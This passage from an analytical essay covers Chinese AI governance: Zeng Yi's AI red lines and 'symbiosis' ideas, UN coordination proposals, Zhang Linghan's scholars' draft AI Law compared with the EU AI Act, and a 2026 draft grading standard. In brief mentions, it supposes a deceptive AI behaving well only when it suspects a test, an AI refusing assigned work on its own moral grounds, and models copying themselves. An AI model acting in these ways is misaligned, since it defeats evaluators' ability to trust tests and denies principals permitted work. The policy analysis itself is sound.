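The theory makes the purpose of each line clearer, but it doesn't help an evaluator set a threshold, as Zeng and colleagues' list of open questions shows. It is also looser than the Beijing text in one place. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop AI from helping people design weapons of mass destruction, but Zeng and colleagues put this under their fourth line, which only forbids AI from doing such research *independently*. A chatbot that helped a terrorist design such a weapon would not break that line, though it would probably break the second.

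The second line would be the hardest for governments to accept, because it covers mass surveillance. It allows exceptions where society approves, either through democratic processes or through individual consent. A government that watches its population closely, as China's does, would presumably claim to have that approval, and a technical evaluator could not determine whether it did.

### Living alongside advanced AI

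Zeng and colleagues call red lines "preventive thinking", which starts from distrust of advanced AI. They want to use it alongside "constructive thinking", which starts from trust and aims for humans and AI to live in harmony. Engineers would try to give AI good values, and red lines would limit the damage if those values failed.

In his own talks, Zeng tends to favour a constructive approach. His slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* present a move from preventing risk, which he labels passive, to "optimizing symbiosis", which he labels active. He thinks making AI follow human values is not enough, because human values have to change too. He told Sanders that if people became kinder to other animals, they might be able to teach a superintelligence to be "super altruistic". Presumably such an AI would protect people because it cared about them, even after it became too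 powerful for them to restrain.

Parts of Zeng's account of morality could become a test. His slides break morality down into abilities such as recognising oneself, telling oneself from others, feeling empathy and acting altruistically. His team has worked on self-recognition in robots and on what he calls "very initial" altruistic behaviour. An evaluator could put a system in a simulation where it earns points for delivering parcels, have it meet another agent that is stuck, and count how often the system gives up points to help.

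However, the score would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a deceptive system could help whenever it suspected a test. Zeng in particular cannot easily take helpful behaviour at face value, since he insists that current AI can say "I think" with no "I" behind the words. His hope that human values will improve also leaves the evaluator without a settled standard for judging behaviour. If an AI refused, out of concern for the animals, to help run a slaughterhouse, an evaluator using today's values might fail it even though the kinder future society Zeng hopes for might approve.

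Symbiosis can guide research, but an evaluator could not yet use it to pass or fail a system. On the same slides, Zeng proposes a red line for humans as well, which is never to give up "meaningful and sufficient" control. This narrower idea is much easier to check, because an inspector could find out whether a weapon fires without a person's approval, how long that person has to decide, and how many decisions they face in an hour.

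### The United Nations and common tests

Zeng asked the Security Council in 2023 to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts would find it easier than diplomats to agree. He has since described the UN mostly as a coordinator. "We cannot expect one platform to solve all problems," he said in October 2025, according to CGTN's *Expert* (2025). He thinks the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation should handle their own problems, but that only the UN can coordinate their efforts.

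A month later, at Yenching Academy, he conceded that the UN is inefficient and short of resources, but called it the only legitimate body in which all countries have fair representation. He also said global AI governance was "at risk of failure", and that countries should stop looking for a unified model and agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy protection.

The most detailed plan Zeng has helped to produce is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in December 2025. He led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and Zhang Linghan contributed. The plan criticizes export controls and "small cliques" in language that resembles Chinese diplomacy, perhaps because the listed writing group came from Zeng's institutes, the conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

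The authors want countries to build open test platforms and shared sets of test questions, and to publish regular joint assessments of the most advanced models. Standards bodies would review AI safety standards on a fixed schedule. Major economies would be the first to recognise each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses. Countries would also align how they grade AI risks, because otherwise a model could count as high-risk in one country and ordinary in another.

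The authors admit that international rules take years to negotiate while AI changes in months or even weeks. Their solution is partly to match the level of the talks to the risk, with experts handling routine matters and national leaders joining only for the most serious ones. Technical work could then go ahead without waiting for a treaty.

It helps much less with their boldest proposals, which are a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly and some power of oversight, and emergency arrangements for suspending dangerous research or halting the release of a model. States would have to agree to such powers beforehand, probably in the kind of slow negotiation the authors complain about, and the plan leaves open who would order a halt. A new UN authority also fits poorly with Zeng's advice at Yenching Academy to pursue specific solutions, which the shared test questions follow much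 more closely.

Zeng's team also compares countries' AI governance in its AGILE Index. The framework cites the index's analysis of an OECD database, in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database draws on news reports, so growing press interest in AI probably accounts for part of the increase. Only six of the 40 countries in a related AI safety index had signed all five of the main international safety declarations. These signatures do not show whether a country tests AI systems.

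Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also chair AIR Net, an international research network that began in 2025, with Zhang as a member and Xue as an adviser. Its founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), calls on researchers to supply evidence about risks and help form international standards, but does not propose any.

By the time he spoke to Sanders, Zeng was impatient with statements of this kind. He said consensus was no longer enough and the world needed "concrete, implementable" and technically feasible actions. The UN could coordinate them only if the United States took part, and the American reaction to the panel was not encouraging. According to Pekingnology, the *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set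 the global standard. Bessent did propose an alert system for AI incidents to China that September, but in bilateral talks outside the UN.

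## Zhang Linghan and the scholars' draft AI Law: how to sort AI by risk

Zeng's red lines rule out certain behaviour for every AI system. Zhang and her co-drafters instead set out to decide which systems need closer supervision and what their makers should have to do. They call these systems critical AI. Their draft bans no type of AI outright and exempts free open-source AI.

### Two drafts that readers often confuse

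Zhou Hui led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences team that drafted the Model Law of August 2023. In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2023), a new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of sensitive products and services. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list, and would file information with the office about everything else. Only a company established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could get a permit, so an American developer could not apply in its own name.

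*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would have existing ministries supervise AI in their own fields, with a national mechanism to coordinate them. It includes neither the list nor the office. A company could release a product without permission unless another law required a licence. The company would first have to assess the risks, but it could do this itself and, for ordinary AI, would not have to submit the report to anyone.

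Permits would let officials stop a dangerous model before anyone could use it. But the office could spend up to 55 days on each application, and a company would have to apply again whenever an improvement changed the risks. That is a heavy burden for developers who release a new model every few months.

Zhou defended the list at a roundtable on AI legislation that also included Zhang's group (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, 2024). He thought unclear risk grades would leave companies unable to plan. The lawyer Mingli Shi had made much the same complaint about the list in Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, because the Model Law has no criteria for what goes on it. Both teams left the hardest decisions for officials to make later.

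Shi also doubted that a new office would end disputes over jurisdiction unless other agencies lost some of their powers. The scholars' draft leaves supervision divided among agencies, which suits AI in hospitals and cars but not general-purpose models. Cheng Ying, one of Zhang's co-drafters, conceded part of this at the roundtable, citing a British white paper's point that general models do not fit any single regulator's remit. With supervision divided, a foreign safety institute worried about a Chinese frontier model would have to work out which ministry to contact.

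Zhou's team has since softened its draft. Version 2.0, from April 2024, requires services outside the negative list to file only when they have enough users. In June 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues published *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which adds incentives for open-source AI but keeps the list.

### How the scholars' draft sorts AI

Article 61 requires regulators to grade AI by its importance to the economy and society as well as by the harm it could do. Software that schedules the cranes at a huge port could therefore rank high even if a failure only left ships waiting. China's Data Security Law sorts data in much the same way.

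The Model Law has a similar formula for its negative list, but it considers the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally used the AI. The scholars' draft drops this condition, so it can also cover harm from a system that works as its maker intended, such as software that unfairly rejects loan applicants.

Article 50 then picks out critical AI, which includes:

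- AI applied to critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models, which other developers can adapt for many purposes, above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that recommends which emergency patients doctors should see first. If regulators notify the company that its system is critical, the company has seven working days to register on a national platform. It must set up a security office and publish contact details for the person responsible. At least once a year it must assess the system's risks, fix any problems and report to the regulators. If the company finds that the system underrates chest pain in women, it must tell the hospitals. After an incident, it must activate an emergency plan and report "promptly", and it may switch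 the system off.

If the system harms a patient, the company must compensate the patient unless it proves it was not at fault. A provider of ordinary AI is liable if it failed to meet its duties under the law. Fines for serious violations reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The company may carry out the yearly assessment itself, so the requirement is weaker than it sounds. Regulators can check with random inspections and their own tests, but the draft does not set a minimum number.

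Article 77 adds duties for general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in many fields. Developers must use value alignment (training a model to act on human values) and other methods to keep this AI safe, and they must regularly assess it and report the results. The definition fits today's chatbots, although the English translation heads the article "AGI", which suggests a future human-like machine. It has no size threshold, so the developer of a small chatbot could have to assess its safety regularly even if the chatbot is outside the critical class. The article contains no equivalent of Zeng's red lines. If copying itself counts as a risk, a developer has to assess whether a model might do it, but the law does not forbid it.

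### Three cases under the draft and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Both models in the table exceed that threshold.

| Case | Scholars' draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large model with free, openly licensed weights | Outside the law, under Article 95 | Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
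| Closed model of the same size | Critical AI if it reaches a level that regulators have yet to set | Systemic risk, with the same duties |
| AI running a power grid | Critical AI | High-risk if it is a safety component |

The gap is largest for the open model. The EU exempts free open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. At the roundtable, co-drafter Han Xuzhi defended the Chinese draft's exclusion, arguing that the provider of an open model can hardly control what others do with it and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. But this lack of control is also a reason to test before release, because the provider cannot take the model back afterwards. The exclusion would also cover many of the most capable Chinese models, so foreign laboratories could be testing a model that nobody in China had to assess.

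The draft is less clear about a grid operator that downloads a free model and builds its control system on it. Article 95, read literally, might exclude that system too. But Han's explanation is narrower, since he wanted to exempt the act of giving a model away. Article 90 also makes those who build on a foundation model liable for illegal uses. The operator would therefore probably still be covered, but a legislature should say so. It should also define "open-source", because some developers publish a model's weights under a licence that restricts their use.

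For the closed model, the two texts impose fairly similar duties, but the draft sets no numerical threshold for when they apply. At the roundtable, Zhang described the threshold as a certain level of *capability*, whereas the draft lists computing power, parameters and scale of use. These measures can give different results, since a newer model may do more with less computing power. Regulators could update the threshold more easily if the number is not written into the statute. But until they set one, a developer cannot know whether its model is critical, and a foreign government cannot know which Chinese models have gone through the stricter process.

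The Chinese and European classes match best on the power grid, but the European rule covers AI used as a safety component, such as software that disconnects an overloaded line, and may leave out a program that forecasts next month's demand. The Chinese wording could cover both. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes guidance with practical examples to help companies decide such cases.

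European companies originally had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses of this kind.

The draft also has no counterpart to Europe's bans. The EU prohibits some forms of social scoring, while Article 76 of the draft permits social credit scoring as long as it does not infringe people's rights, including equal access to public services. Yang Jianjun, another co-drafter, was closer to the European position than the draft is. He argued at the roundtable that the law should prevent AI systems from rating people socially or monitoring their emotions at work and in education, but the draft prevents neither practice.

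### What the draft offers other countries

Article 78 commits China to helping write international AI rules and standards and to promoting those with "broad consensus". It also mentions China's role as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. But it has no procedure for adopting a foreign standard, and a government could comply just by attending meetings.

Article 79 gives China the right to take countermeasures if another country discriminates against Chinese people or organisations over AI. American export controls on AI chips are the obvious target. The article doesn't exempt safety work, so China could respond to a chip ban by refusing to discuss safety tests.

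Article 80 provides for aid to developing countries to narrow gaps in AI and in the ability to govern it. This aid may do more than Article 78 to spread Chinese standards. A regulator who learned to test models in a Chinese course, using Chinese test questions, would have a good reason to keep using those questions.

Under Article 64, the state promotes "mutual recognition" of AI security assessments. This probably means that one Chinese regulator should accept a report written for another, though the provision resembles Xue's proposal when read alone. The article is in the chapter on domestic supervision, beside plans for a national testing platform, and does not mention foreign results. At the roundtable, Cheng reported that companies were struggling with overlaps between model assessments and ethics reviews, which also supports this reading.

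Article 11 of the Model Law does promote mutual recognition with other countries, but of rules and standards rather than test results. So neither text would set up what Xue wants, though a legislature could get closer by adding foreign laboratories to Article 64.

### Has Zhang changed her mind about a general law?

In her November 2023 interview with Global Times, Zhang recommended that countries cooperate where they already agree. She pointed to President Biden's new executive order on AI, which resembled Chinese rules in two respects: watermarks for AI-generated content and assessments that companies carry out in advance. Similar domestic rules are a weak basis for cooperation, though, if either country can drop its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while China issued detailed labelling rules that year.

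She also said that a model's risks differ with the language of its users, and that a Chinese chatbot needs particular screening for ambiguity, sarcasm and insulting slang. If she is right, laboratories cannot simply translate English test questions into Chinese and expect the scores to mean the same thing. Countries could share a method for testing offensive content but would need different questions. Language matters less when testing whether a model can break into a computer.

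In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), an article on what kind of AI law China needs, Zhang argued for a general law that would aim to promote development, state general principles, and leave lawmakers to fill in the details over time. At the roundtable she called China a "leading chaser" in AI and quoted the line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. This view explains much of the draft's leniency, including the open-source exclusion and lighter penalties for companies with good compliance systems. But if China needs these concessions because it is behind, they should shrink as it catches up. Regulators could adjust the grades under Article 61, but only the legislature could remove the open-source exclusion in Article 95.

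Two years later, Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) praised China's "small, fast and targeted" rules. She described how regulators had dealt in turn with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and, in 2026, companion chatbots that users may come to depend on emotionally. She wrote that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge.

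This may be less of a retreat from the draft than it sounds, because the same article calls these rules part of a transition to a more comprehensive legal framework. Her 2024 article had already recommended completing the system gradually. She seems to still want China to have a general law but to see it as less urgent. Some of the change may be tact, since she was writing in English for a state newspaper after the authorities had chosen the gradual route.

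Zhang now counts it as a strength that China regulates "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This differs substantially from the scholars' draft, which would put duties on a large foundation model because of its size and use, before it had hurt anyone. Waiting for visible harm works tolerably well for deepfakes, since regulators can respond to the first cases, but poorly for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first case could be a catastrophe.

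### Why China still has no AI law

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. The legislature was more cautious, and its 2024 plan listed only preparatory work on AI's "healthy development".

In spring 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, said a comprehensive AI law was not immediately urgent. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that he was also reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, writes that China removed a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 agenda. However, the State Council's plan for 2026 includes comprehensive AI legislation.

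The 2026 plan of the legislature's Standing Committee lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, and none of them is an AI law. AI's "healthy development" appears further down, among projects for officials to research and draft, with deliberation "as circumstances allow". On 3 November 2026, an official of the main planning agency promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, but Caixin's report gives no date for a bill. Three days later, with no general AI bill yet before them, lawmakers approved China's membership in WAICO by ratifying its founding agreement, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

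Narrower bills have moved faster. The 2026 plan mentions cyberbullying in the same sentence as AI, but in July the internet regulator published a draft cyberbullying law that covers AI-enabled abuse (AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026). In August, lawmakers reviewed a revised road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Both bills fit the targeted method Zhang now defends.

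### The July 2026 draft standard

With the law still pending, the standards committee TC260 published a draft national standard on 15 July 2026 for classifying and grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator would first classify an application by its setting, its task, and its level of capability and autonomy. They would then assign it one of five grades, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on the probability and severity of its risks. These risks cover computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics.

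An AI system receives the strictest grade that applies to it. For example, a system that rations electricity is graded major if it poses a low risk to information but a major risk to the physical world.

This method is closer to the European idea of risk than Article 61 is, because it has no separate grade for importance to the economy. A technical committee has thus proposed something like the EU's approach, though a senior legislator was reluctant to borrow that approach for a law. China Briefing also sees the resemblance but warns companies not to treat the two systems as equivalent, partly because the Chinese one gives more weight to effects on thinking and ethics.

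The standard also differs from the scholars' draft in that it grades applications, so it would still cover a grid operator's control system built on a free open model. A powerful model that nobody had yet put into a product might have no grade, whereas the scholars' draft could treat a closed model as critical because of its size and use.

Such standards are voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law. Companies have until 13 September 2027 to object to the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* tracker. That is less than three months before the date the Commission proposed for Europe's high-risk duties. Until then, anyone who wants to match Chinese grades to European ones will probably have to work with a Chinese draft.
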